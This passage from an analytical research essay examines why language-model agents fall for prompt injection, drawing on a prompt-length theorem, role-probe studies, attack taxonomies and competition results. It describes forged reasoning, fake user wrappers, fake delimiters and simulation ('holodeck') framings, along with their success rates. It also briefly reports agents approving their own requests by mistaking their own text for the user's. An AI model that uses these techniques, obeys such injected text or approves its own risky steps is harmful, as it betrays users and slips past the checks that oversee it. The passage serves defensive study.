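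The reply to Nardo's argument about villains relied on the same property, so a real model may drift on its own output after all. But Falck and colleagues give no reason to think it drifts toward villains in particular.

These experiments mostly support the prediction that more evidence for a rival character shifts behavior further, though each additional piece usually adds less. A gradual shift in log odds produces an abrupt change in behavior, so an attack that has failed at every length tried may be close to working. However, the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 and presented the evidence as a conversation in which an assistant had already misbehaved many times, not as an email or web page inside a tool result. Evidence might not accumulate in the same way when a role tag attributes it to a third party.

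Another result from Anil and colleagues suggests caution in measuring evidence by the number of sentences. A short warning, placed before and after a prompt with 205 harmful examples, reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Placing examples of refusals at the start reduced it only to 54%. If the success rates represented the model's beliefs, the warning would have divided the odds by about 77 and the refusals by 1.3. Simulator theory can accommodate this by giving the warning a very large likelihood ratio, but it did not predict how large the ratio would be.

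### A theorem about prompts of sufficient length

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues turned the mixture picture into a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), citing both Andreas and Nardo for the underlying idea. They start with a function that scores any sentence from −1 to +1 on some behavior, such as politeness. The model's expected score after a prompt s is the average score of its next sentence.

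They then assume that the model's probability distribution over whole stretches of text is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊.

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, and it must be above zero. The bad component's expected score must also be at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Finally, the two components must remain distinguishable. However many sentences have already been drawn from P₋, the log likelihood ratio in favor of P₋ for the next sentence drawn from it must average more than a fixed number β > 0. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two components' predictions. Each additional sentence from P₋ then adds more than β to the log odds, on average.

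Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. Training that makes the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the sum in the second bracket.

The proof builds the prompt out of the bad component's own text. After n sentences from P₋, the expected log ratio log [P₋(s)/P₊(s)] is above βn, so at least one sequence of n sentences reaches that value. Reading this sequence moves the mixture's weight toward P₋ by Bayes' rule. The gap between the whole model's expected score and the bad component's is then at most

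2 · [(1 − α)/α] · [P₊(s)/P₋(s)].

Once the last ratio is below αε/4, the gap is smaller than ε, and solving for n gives the stated length.

Wolf and colleagues estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for the Llama models they studied. With the values least favorable to the attacker and ε = 0.1, the bound is about seven sentences. They could not extract the components of a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave badly and used its output as prompts for the original. A few sentences were enough to change the original's behavior, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. In the same tests, β was five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

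The theorem does not rule out making a model safe through training. If training removes the bad component completely, so that α = 0, the bound becomes infinite. Bad outputs never become strictly impossible, but scattered, unlikely ones do not by themselves form a component that stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one.

Distinguishability may also fail. Wolf and colleagues show that the attack remains possible even if the average evidence gained per sentence shrinks toward zero as a power law, though the required length then grows faster. But if the gains shrink so quickly that their sum stays finite, the attacker may never collect enough evidence. The curve Bigelow and colleagues fitted has no such limit on total evidence, but they fitted it to conversations of at most 128 examples.

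An extension of the theorem covers conversations, where the model's own replies count against the attacker. If the model refuses an early request, the refusal is text that the well-behaved component would be likely to write, so the attacker has to supply more text to compensate. The same should apply inside an agent's loop. A remark by the agent that the second email contains an odd request is evidence for a careful assistant, while a search for the contract is evidence for one that is following the stranger's plan.

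### A careful assistant reading a hostile email

The theorem treats the prompt as text that one of the two components might have produced. In the inbox example, the attacker wrote the email and would have written the same one whether a careful or a gullible assistant was going to open it, so its likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is close to 1. The ratio of 4 per sentence only makes sense if the model attributes the sentences to someone whose words reveal what the assistant is doing, such as the user. For text that the model correctly attributes to a stranger, β is close to zero, and the bound on prompt length does not guarantee that the attack will work.

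A good simulator of a careful assistant should predict that the assistant reads the email, at most mentions the instructions in it, and carries on with the summary. Novelists often do the same when they write a con artist's speech and then a character who is not fooled by it. The context here may imply a refusal, so we should not expect a model to obey a stranger just because it continues whatever its context implies.

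An attacker can exploit either of two terms in the mixture formula. The first is P(h|c), the weights on the hypotheses, which an injection can shift when the model mistakes a stranger's words for the user's. The second is P(y|h,c), the behavior expected under a given hypothesis. The model may correctly attribute the email to a stranger and still predict that this Assistant does what strangers ask. Post-training could produce such an Assistant by rewarding compliance with anything phrased as an instruction. Pretraining might contribute too, since people have more reason to publish the transcript of an injection that worked than of one that an assistant ignored.

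In the worked example, the result depends heavily on who wrote the five sentences. Suppose they have their full likelihood ratio of 1,024 if the user wrote them and a ratio of 1 if a stranger did. A model that starts with a 10% credence that the user wrote them should use the weighted average, 0.1 × 1,024 + 0.9 × 1 = 103.3. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives a probability of about 9% that the model follows the stranger's plan.

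In that calculation, the wording of the five sentences changes the model's estimate of who wrote them. They fit a user with such a plan well enough to raise the probability that the user wrote them from 10% to 18%. If something outside the text held that probability at 10%, the result would be 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 5%.

| Initial credence that the user wrote the text | Probability of following the plan, if wording can change the credence | Probability of following the plan, if the credence stays fixed |
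|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.15% |

If the model is certain that the user didn't write the five sentences, the probability stays at its starting value of 0.1%. The sentences therefore have almost no effect on a model that is rarely wrong about where text comes from, even if it has been taught nothing about harmful requests.

### When the attacker forges the author

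An attacker can respond by adding evidence that the email comes from the user. Suppose the email opens with five more sentences, each four times as likely to come from the user as from a stranger, perhaps because they mention the user's current task in the user's usual tone. A 0.1% credence that the user wrote the email then rises to 51%. The original five sentences now bring the probability of following the plan to about 34%, so doubling the email's length removes most of the protection.

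Role tags are supposed to prevent this. Suppose training has taught a model to treat the tool tag as a million times more likely around a stranger's text than around the user's. If the odds were even before the tag, ten forged sentences with a ratio of 4 each would cancel it, since 4¹⁰ is slightly more than a million. If each further sentence lost force at the illustrative rate used earlier, the attacker would need about a hundred, which still fits on an ordinary web page. As long as the tag is strong but not conclusive evidence and each forged sentence keeps some of its force, a long enough forgery will outweigh the tag.

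But a good predictor would discount forged sentences. Attackers have every reason to imitate users, so a user's tone inside a tool result is also what one would expect from an attacker. For a model that has learned this, the ratio per sentence falls to about 1, and extra length no longer helps the forgery. The ratio might even fall below 1, because a real user has their own channel and little reason to insist, from inside an email, that they are the user. Simulator theory is consistent with both a model that a long forgery persuades and one that treats the forgery as a sign of an attack. Which of them describes current agents depends on how much weight they give a tag relative to the wording inside it, and the experiments of Ye and colleagues suggest that the wording often has more influence.

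## How models judge who is speaking

Simulator theory predicts that a model will judge who is speaking partly by how the text reads, even when a role tag identifies the speaker. Ye and colleagues tested this most directly, although they never mention the theory. They measured which role a model internally assigns to each token and found that wording usually affects the assignment more than the tag does. They call this effect role confusion and argue that it causes prompt injection, since a command in a web page can hijack an agent just by sounding like the user.

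### Probes trained on tags alone

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations depend on that token and everything before it. A linear probe is a classifier that uses weighted sums of the activations to estimate the probability of each of several categories.

A probe for roles that is trained on real conversations might learn to recognize style instead, because tags and style go together there. Text in user tags is mostly questions and requests, and text in reasoning tags is notes the model writes to itself. If the probe learned to recognize questions, it would label a question on a web page as user text, regardless of which role the model assigned to it.

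Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and making five copies of each passage, one each in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. Because the copies had the same wording, the probe could only tell them apart by how the tag changed the activations of the words inside it. They left out the activations of the tags themselves and added random filler where a role's usual position might have revealed the role.

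The trained probe gives a probability for each role at any token. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "userness" and the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. Because the probe has only learned the effect of tags, its output for untagged text should be close to chance unless something else about the text changes the activations in the same way.

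### When the wording and the tag disagree

The first test used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's. When the researchers removed every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83%. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags, and the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% userness.

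They repeated the test with 200 conversations on four models, this time using tool tags, as in an injection.

| Model | Userness of user text in user tags | Userness of the same text in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

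Tool tags lowered userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. It would have been near zero if the tags alone determined which role the models perceived. Text in the assistant's style was even less affected, keeping 85 to 98% of its "assistantness" in tool tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that these models do not separate being tagged as a role from sounding like one, and that both feed one internal feature.

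There are reasons to be careful with the exact percentages. The researchers accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, but tags and style match in those conversations, so a probe that responds mainly to style would pass as easily as one that follows the tags. The reasoning role is also harder to study in most models. Ye and colleagues report in a later writeup that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well, but few separated reasoning as cleanly as gpt-oss-20b.

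### Forged reasoning

An internal measurement matters for security only if it predicts how the model behaves. Ye and colleagues tested behavior by forging the text a model has most reason to trust, its own reasoning. They had a second model write a short passage that imitated the target's private reasoning and concluded that a harmful request was allowed. They then put the passage next to the request in the user's message. Without the forgery, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests. Adding it raised the average to about 60%, though the rate was 17 to 52% for the GPT-5 family.

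The forged argument worked almost as often with absurd grounds, such as the user wearing a green shirt, as with plausible ones (60% versus 63% of the time). A model that treated the passage as a claim by the user should have detected that the shirt was irrelevant. Ye and colleagues infer that the model treated the passage as its own earlier conclusion.

Forged reasoning also worked from inside a web page. In one test, agents were asked to summarize a page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model. The probes measured an average of 51% userness for the command and 84% CoTness for the forged reasoning, although both arrived in tool tags.

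The researchers then rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the stylistic habits of the target's reasoning. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In a finer version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, they changed one aspect of the style at a time.

| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
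| Most typical two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five most typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped syntax turned into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| All of these mannerisms removed | 20% | 10% |

This is the best evidence in the study because the researchers deliberately changed the style and then saw the behavior change. Persuasiveness seems to matter little here, given how well the green shirt argument worked, so it is unlikely that the rewriting changed the behavior by making the argument less persuasive. The style could still trigger compliance without affecting the model's judgment of who is speaking, with CoTness rising alongside. The close match between the two columns makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

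CoTness also started low in a forged passage and climbed as the model read on, eventually matching or exceeding that of the model's genuine reasoning. A model that accumulates evidence about the speaker would behave this way. Ye and colleagues speculate that the same process could help explain why attacks with hundreds of examples work, but they did not test this.

These forgeries targeted models from 2025. By mid-2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models mostly resisted them, apparently because training had made the models less likely to follow reasoning that didn't sound like their own.

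### A false user in a web page

Attacks on agents usually imitate the user, and users have no single style that could be removed. Ye and colleagues therefore kept one command fixed and varied the text around it. They wrote 212 wrappers, some of which stated that the command came from the user. Others attributed it to a tool, imitated the chat formats of other models, or gave no hint about its source. They planted the wrapped commands in Wikipedia articles and had gpt-oss-20b summarize the articles 1,000 times.

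The probes measured the userness of the command before the model had produced any output. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Wrappers that named the user as the source made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by userness. Merely claiming that the text came from the user shifted the model's activations in the same direction as a genuine user tag.

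This result is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the change of style. Models may simply comply more often with text that mentions a user, whoever they take its author to be. The researchers partly addressed this with a regression that held the claimed role constant. The log odds of success rose by 6.01 as userness went from 0 to 1, so a rise of ten percentage points in userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds. The wrappers still differed in other ways, and the researchers did not directly manipulate userness inside the model.

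In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting system and user instructions. A probe predicted with up to 97% accuracy which instruction the model would follow. The researchers then tested whether a probe's direction controlled the outcome by adding it to the model's activations during generation. In a set of four conflicts, the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system instruction only from 13% to 16%, while a different direction, averaged from four probes, raised it to 53%. An accurate probe may therefore detect something that correlates with the model's decision but doesn't cause it.

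Role confusion also occurs without an attacker. Ye and colleagues point to reports that Anthropic's Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and later acts on it as if the user had sent it. If an agent needs the user's permission for risky steps, the model could in effect approve its own request.

### Position, task type and other shortcuts

Position, like style, can outweigh a tag. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the beginning registered as nearly 100% system text, while the genuine system prompt registered at about 5%. The model had apparently learned to treat whatever comes first as system text. This would explain why instructions late in a long system prompt tend to lose their authority. This cue gives the author of a hostile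 email little help in posing as the developer, since an email arrives well after the start.

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already found this habit in models' behavior. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the system message set a task, and the user's message could be read either as material for the task or as a new request. One system message asked whether the answer to a question would be factual, opinion-based or hypothetical. The user's message was "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply was "Hypothetical". After training, the model resisted 90% of the attacks in one test set, up from 10%.

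However, the model had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appeared, rather than to tell the roles apart. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies stayed largely the same. Adding swapped examples to the training data fixed this, but the model then relied on a second shortcut and gave special authority to the text nearest the beginning. In one attack test, putting a few bland sentences before the key instruction cut the model's accuracy from 100% to less than 50%. The researchers got a similar decline by changing only the numbers that mark each token's position.

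In another test, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to resist attacks and then added a line telling it to ignore its restrictions. The model should refuse when the line is in the user's message but may comply when the developer has put it in the system message. Before the training, the model refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. Afterward, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The training had taught the model to recognize a suspicious sentence but had made it less sensitive to who wrote it.

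Zverev and colleagues proposed a more general measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. As *ASIDE* (2025) describes it, the test uses 9,160 instruction-input pairs. The tester inserts an unrelated request into either the instruction or the input and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it carries out the request when it is in the instruction but not when it is in the input.

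A model may score low on this test because it mistakes the request for part of its instructions, or because it identifies the request as data but carries it out anyway. The mixture formula separates the same two errors. Role probes can help tell them apart because they measure the model's internal representation of the source separately from its behavior. If a model followed a command with high toolness, it probably did not misidentify the source.

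### Newer models and mixed cues

Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters but ran the agent correlation and the position test on only the smallest. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) extended the behavioral tests to leading commercial models. The attacks copied the user's writing style and included typed imitations of role tags. A model would refuse many of the requests in such tests no matter who made them, so the researchers compared each model's compliance with injected requests to its compliance with the same requests from the real user.

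In AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agents, GPT-5.4 carried out 50% of the requests when the user made them and 48% when a tool result contained them. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29% and 30%, respectively, so the tool tag gave essentially no protection. In a simpler environment, where the user's and the attacker's tasks came from the same pool, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

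The attacker in these tests could put any characters in the tool result, which some real tools don't allow. With a format that altered quotation marks and line breaks, both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 followed injected requests about 83% as often as the user's. In AgentDojo's default format, the attack worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5.

To separate the effects of wording and tags, Edelman and colleagues showed models a conversation and asked whether a given snippet came from a tool. In one version, a single message contained real messages from several speakers, so the wording pointed to the wrong source. In the other, the messages contained random web text, and only typed imitation tags were misleading. Misleading wording had almost no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation tags did mislead it. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading wording. Results changed with the phrasing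 of the question, so the comparison between models is rough, but it shows that wording is not the dominant cue in every model.

Training a model to ignore misleading wording did little to help it ignore imitations of its own tags, and vice versa. Qwen3.5-27B initially failed every trial of both kinds. After training against misleading wording, it answered all new trials of that kind correctly but still failed every trial with imitation tags. Training against imitation tags fixed those failures, but the model still failed every trial with misleading wording.

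The same researchers offer the most specific criticism of the original probes. They refitted probes of that type in more than 100 configurations, and even the best were much worse at detecting attacks than probes trained on whole artificial conversations made of random tokens. The new probes detected more than 99% of the attacks that had fooled the models, with no false alarms on the clean test data. This weakens confidence in figures such as 76% or 88% userness, which come from the older method. But it supports the main claim, because the new probes also showed that models represent injected text as something other than tool output.

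Edelman and colleagues also ran a test without probes, asking Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B whether the user had sent a particular passage. In their tests, the models misattributed part of a tool result to the user exactly when that part was an injection that fooled them. The answers are useless for detecting attacks, since an attacker can add an instruction about how to answer, but they agree with the probe results about what goes wrong.

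In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) partly tested role confusion on two other open models, with 2,000 attacks on each. They adapted the role probes to score how much injected text resembled system text. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 50% is no better than guessing. On Qwen3.6, the figure was 82% for successful attacks and 63% for failed ones. On Gemma 4, it was 80% and 76%. Successful attacks therefore tended to resemble system text more than failed ones did on both models, as role confusion predicts.

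A measure of how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, at 95% and 89%. Both measures may reflect the same mistake, since a model that takes a command to be the user's would presumably attend to it more. Attention is also closer to the final output, which may explain the better results. However, attention could also move because a passage is striking or urgent, even if the model is not mistaken about who wrote it.

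### How much the tags still count

Models don't ignore tags entirely, though some of these results might suggest that they do. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) tested imitation tags by keeping the visible text identical and changing only whether the software encoded the tags as genuine special tokens or as ordinary text. Edelman and colleagues report that the attack was less effective with ordinary text, so the genuine token must affect the model in some way beyond its spelling.

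Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how much the system tag affects compliance in eight models. They gave each model two conflicting instructions and compared how often it followed one of them when that instruction was in the system message and the other in the user message, and when both were in one user message. The system tag raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B and by 20 in gpt-oss-20b. It had almost no effect in two models and lowered compliance in three, by as much as 29 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect grew with model size.

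The result for gpt-oss-20b is hard to reconcile with the claim that its system tag doesn't affect what the model perceives. But Ye and colleagues placed the tag 100 tokens into the text, while it normally appears at the start. The tag may work only in its usual place, or it may influence behavior through activations that the probe doesn't capture.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models with up to 122 billion parameters. They kept each instruction's wording fixed and separately varied its position, its role tag and a plain-text label naming its source. When choosing a tool or file location, the models followed a policy less often if it was in the genuine system or developer message than if the same text was in a user message with a label. This held for every model, with reasoning on or off, and the difference ranged from 6 to 49 points.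 The labels thus had at least some of the influence that Ye and colleagues found for bare claims about the speaker.

The effect of position varied across model families. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models usually followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, Qwen 3 tended to follow the later one, while gpt-oss favored the developer's message over later ones. The conflicts were harmless, such as how to format a name, so we can infer little from them about how the models treat a suspicious request. The results do suggest that the finding about early text in gpt-oss-20b may not hold for other families.

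### Confirmation or compatibility

The prediction that models judge who is speaking by how the text reads has held up well. No model in these studies consistently treated the role tag as decisive. Even Gemini 3.6 Flash, which mostly ignored misleading style, accepted a typed tag that any web page could contain. So in the inbox example, an email's claim to come from the user can have some effect on the model even though the tool tag contradicts it.

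Simulator theory is not the only account that predicts this. Edelman and colleagues explain role confusion as shortcut learning, in which a model picks up whatever cue works on its training data. They show how a very small network could identify the speaker with the score

z = (1 − w) · C + w · r,

where a positive z means "user" and a negative z means "tool". C is an average, over nearby tokens, of the log of how much more common each token is in user text than in tool text. The value r is +1 if the latest role tag names the user and −1 if it names a tool, and w is the weight on the tag. Suppose an email inside a tool tag uses words that are, on average, twice as common in user text, so that C is about 0.7. With w at 0.3, z is about +0.2 and the network takes the email for the user's. With w at 0.5, z is about −0.15 and it does not.

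In ordinary conversations, the wording and the tag point to the same speaker, so nearly any weighting w of the two gives the right answer, and training does little to favor a safe one. The problem is worse for imitation tags. A network that accepts only genuine tags and one that also accepts typed copies give identical outputs on every conversation without typed copies, so training on such conversations cannot favor the first. This argument doesn't rely on characters or an inferred situation, and it would apply equally to a program that sorts mail by letterhead.

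The score C also differs from the evidence model in which ten forged sentences can outweigh a strong tag. C is an average over a limited stretch of text, so a longer forgery doesn't necessarily count for more. CoTness climbs over a forged passage, which suggests that real models accumulate evidence for a while, but this doesn't show whether they keep accumulating it over a whole web page.

Some details fit shortcuts better than careful inference about the situation. Forged reasoning registered as reasoning more strongly than real reasoning did, at 79% compared with 68%. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "The" raised CoTness when it had no space before it, as at the start of a reasoning segment, but not in its usual form inside a sentence. And if a model had considered who would plausibly write, inside a user's message, that a green shirt permits drug synthesis, it should have suspected the user. Simulator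 theory can account for all this by assuming that the inference is crude, but crude inference is harder to distinguish from reliance on a set of surface cues.

Simulator theory adds a reason for this particular shortcut. Pretraining rewards recognizing speakers by their wording long before role tags appear in training. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the tags are weak because little pretraining text uses that format. A toy experiment by Edelman and colleagues fits the idea. They first trained a small network on artificial conversations, 90% of which had no markers between speakers, and then on conversations with clear tags. After the second phase, the network still relied on the words, although the tags alone would have been enough. Repeating the experiment without the unmarked conversations would show how much of this reliance comes from the first phase.

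Role confusion is therefore compatible with simulator theory and is modest evidence for it over any account in which tags alone identify the speaker. It does not support the strong reading, which says that some text will turn any Assistant into another character. An agent that mistakes an email for its user's request can still be just as loyal to the user, and may send the contract because it believes the user asked for it.

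## What injected text changes: the order, the task, the situation or the character

An email can redirect an agent even when the agent knows a stranger wrote it. The email might convince the agent that a lawyer needs the contract within the hour, that the mailbox is a test copy with no real documents, or that the agent is now a different assistant with different duties. Simulator theory predicts that a change in the apparent situation or character can sometimes redirect an agent even if the text contains no order. This is hard to test because real attacks usually combine several such changes with a plain request.

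### Six ways to ask for a contract

Damianakis and Psounis give the most systematic breakdown of attacks. They hold fixed what the attacker asks for, such as sending a document to an outside address, and look for everything else in the text that an attacker could change to make a model comply. They identify six mechanisms, including the wording of the request itself.

They then measured how often each mechanism occurs in public collections of attacks. They labeled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 more from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise attempts that its defenses caught.

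| What the attacker changes | How the hostile email in the inbox example would do it | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Asks for the contract, or presents sending it as a step in summarizing the mail | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| The apparent source | Uses a layout that imitates a system notice or a message from the user | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| The legibility of the text | Writes the request in code, in another language or in fragments | 5.4% | 68.7% |
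| The reason to comply | Claims authority, a deadline or the user's consent | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| The situation | Says that the mailbox is a simulation, or that the assistant has a new role | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| The form of the response | Dictates how the reply begins, or forbids a refusal | 8.4% | 11.8% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because most attacks combine mechanisms, and the median benchmark template uses two. A language model assigned the labels. On a sample of 300 templates, it agreed with one of the researchers on 98% of the yes-or-no decisions.

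The first row's apparent finding that attacks need an order mostly reflects how the researchers defined their terms. Their taxonomy covers text that carries a request, and a template with no other mechanism is labelled an instruction by default. They had also replaced the specific request in each template with a placeholder, and a placeholder normally counts as a plain command. An email that only described an office where contracts routinely go to an outside reviewer would not fit the scheme well. The 99% figure therefore can't count against the prediction.

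The situation row has a different problem. It covers both the world and the agent's role, including new personas, simulations, fiction, games and claims that the agent has entered a special mode. About 550 of its roughly 630 benchmark templates come from BrowseSafe, a test for browser agents. In the other benchmarks, only about 2% of templates change the situation.

The benchmarks that developers commonly use to evaluate defenses for agents, AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, each test between two and four of the six mechanisms, and none contains a template that changes the situation. If a defense stops every attack in AgentDojo, we still don't know whether it would stop an email claiming that the mailbox is a test copy. Only two of the 13 benchmarks cover all six mechanisms with genuine injections, and they contain 154 and 20 templates.

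Injections in LLMail-Inject changed the situation even less often than those in the benchmarks. Competitors relied on forged sources, hidden text and reasons to comply. Changing the situation may work poorly against a defended email assistant, or competitors may have found other approaches first and stayed with them. The labels record what people tried, whether or not it worked, and only about 1.4% of the distinct submissions to the competition achieved their objective.

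### What worked in a large competition

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, provides success rates for each kind of attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The organizers built 41 scenarios. Agents used tools such as mail or shopping services in 18 of them, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical screen in eight. The attacker controlled one piece of text, and the agent then had a single turn, in which it could call several tools. One scenario closely resembles the inbox example. The user asks whether any emails are urgent, and the attack succeeds if text in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the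 summary.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. A program checked the agent's tool calls, and a language model scored its final reply on criteria such as whether it revealed the injection. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, but they could see the conversation up to the injection and knew which action to trigger, which gave them a large advantage over a stranger sending an email. The organizers disabled reasoning for all but three of the models and asked for any separate filters to be turned off.

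Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These averages include many failed experiments. With repeated attempts, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, excluding four pilot scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The model's family mattered more than its general ability. The correlation between success rates and scores on a test of hard science questions was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

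Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models that could process them. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks that had earlier succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The figures are noisy, since an attack often failed when the researchers repeated it on the same model.

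Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks that succeed despite strong training exploit something more basic in how models follow instructions. Simulator theory could explain why attacks transfer between models by the pretraining text that all the models share. But developers also train all of them to follow instructions, so the transfer results fit either explanation.

To compare strategies, the researchers had language models sort the attempts into 27 overlapping types. The table lists ten of them, classified by what each one mainly changes.

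| Strategy | What it mainly changes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reasoning | Apparent source | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Telling the agent to suppress critical or safety-related thoughts | Form of the response | 13,494 | 4.1% |
| Rewards and threats | Reason to comply | 6,575 | 4.0% |
| Fake delimiters and markup | Apparent source | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | Situation | 9,263 | 3.7% |
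| Fake error with a recovery procedure | Situation | 14,279 | 3.7% |
| New persona for the agent | Character | 13,783 | 3.3% |
| Urgency or emergency | Reason to comply | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Redefined words | Beliefs about the action | 34,273 | 1.9% |
| Emotional appeals | Reason to comply | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Forged reasoning ranked first, as the experiments on role confusion would suggest, even though most of the models had reasoning disabled. In the transfer tests, it dropped to 27%, slightly below forged tool calls, fake delimiters and invented conversation turns, which were at around 30%.

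But the differences are too small to support a strong conclusion. The success rates of the top 20 strategies are all within about one percentage point of each other, and the average over all attempts was 3.2%. Each attempt also used about four strategies at once, so the 3.3% for new personas is the success rate of attacks that combined a persona with other strategies, and we can't infer from it whether the persona helped. Skilled participants may also have favored certain strategies, since the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity.

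### The holodeck attack

The largest family of transferable attacks in the Arena described a simulated environment, or "holodeck", a name from *Star Trek*. One participant wrote all 63 attacks, which had nearly the same wording and together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The text claimed that everything outside a certain block was simulated, and it laid out that block as a control panel for the simulation.

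This is good evidence that one template can work on many models and tasks, but weaker evidence about why it works. The attack's mention of a simulation doesn't add support for simulator theory, because under that theory an accounts department would work as well as a holodeck as the setting.

The holodeck text also changed several things at once. It changed the situation by suggesting that nothing the agent did was real, and the apparent source by presenting the attacker's words as controls that outranked everything else. It then included orders. The simplified example that Dziemian and colleagues print for simulation attacks in general also switches the agent to a new mode and includes a threat to deduct points. They say the combination of the simulated setting and the fake controls led models to treat the injected instructions as privileged.

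Even if the agent acted as it did mainly because it believed the false situation, its character may have stayed the same. A loyal assistant that thought it was in an exercise might mark the deadline email as read, because nobody would miss a real deadline. It would be wrong about the facts but still trying to serve its user.

There is also no count of failures to compare with the 63 attacks, because the researchers looked for families only among successful ones. Comparing the full text with two shorter versions would reveal more. One would keep the control panel but drop the simulation, and the other would keep the simulation but drop the panel and the orders. Simulator theory would gain real support if the second version still worked.

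Four smaller families also transferred between scenarios. One used formal documents that declared the usual guidelines void, another used lines and emojis to present supposedly high-priority rules, and a third began with harmless content such as a job application. Only the fourth came close to changing the agent's character, by assigning it a new ethical "alignment" that governed how it should interpret its rules. This family had six members, all from one participant, and worked in five scenarios on five models.

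### Luring an agent without an order

Injections in real attacks don't always sound like commands. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor got Slack's AI assistant to leak private data by planting a message in a public channel. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the message phrased the attacker's request as a general rule and imitated a system error with a link to log in again. The EchoLeak email was addressed to the employee and never mentioned an AI.

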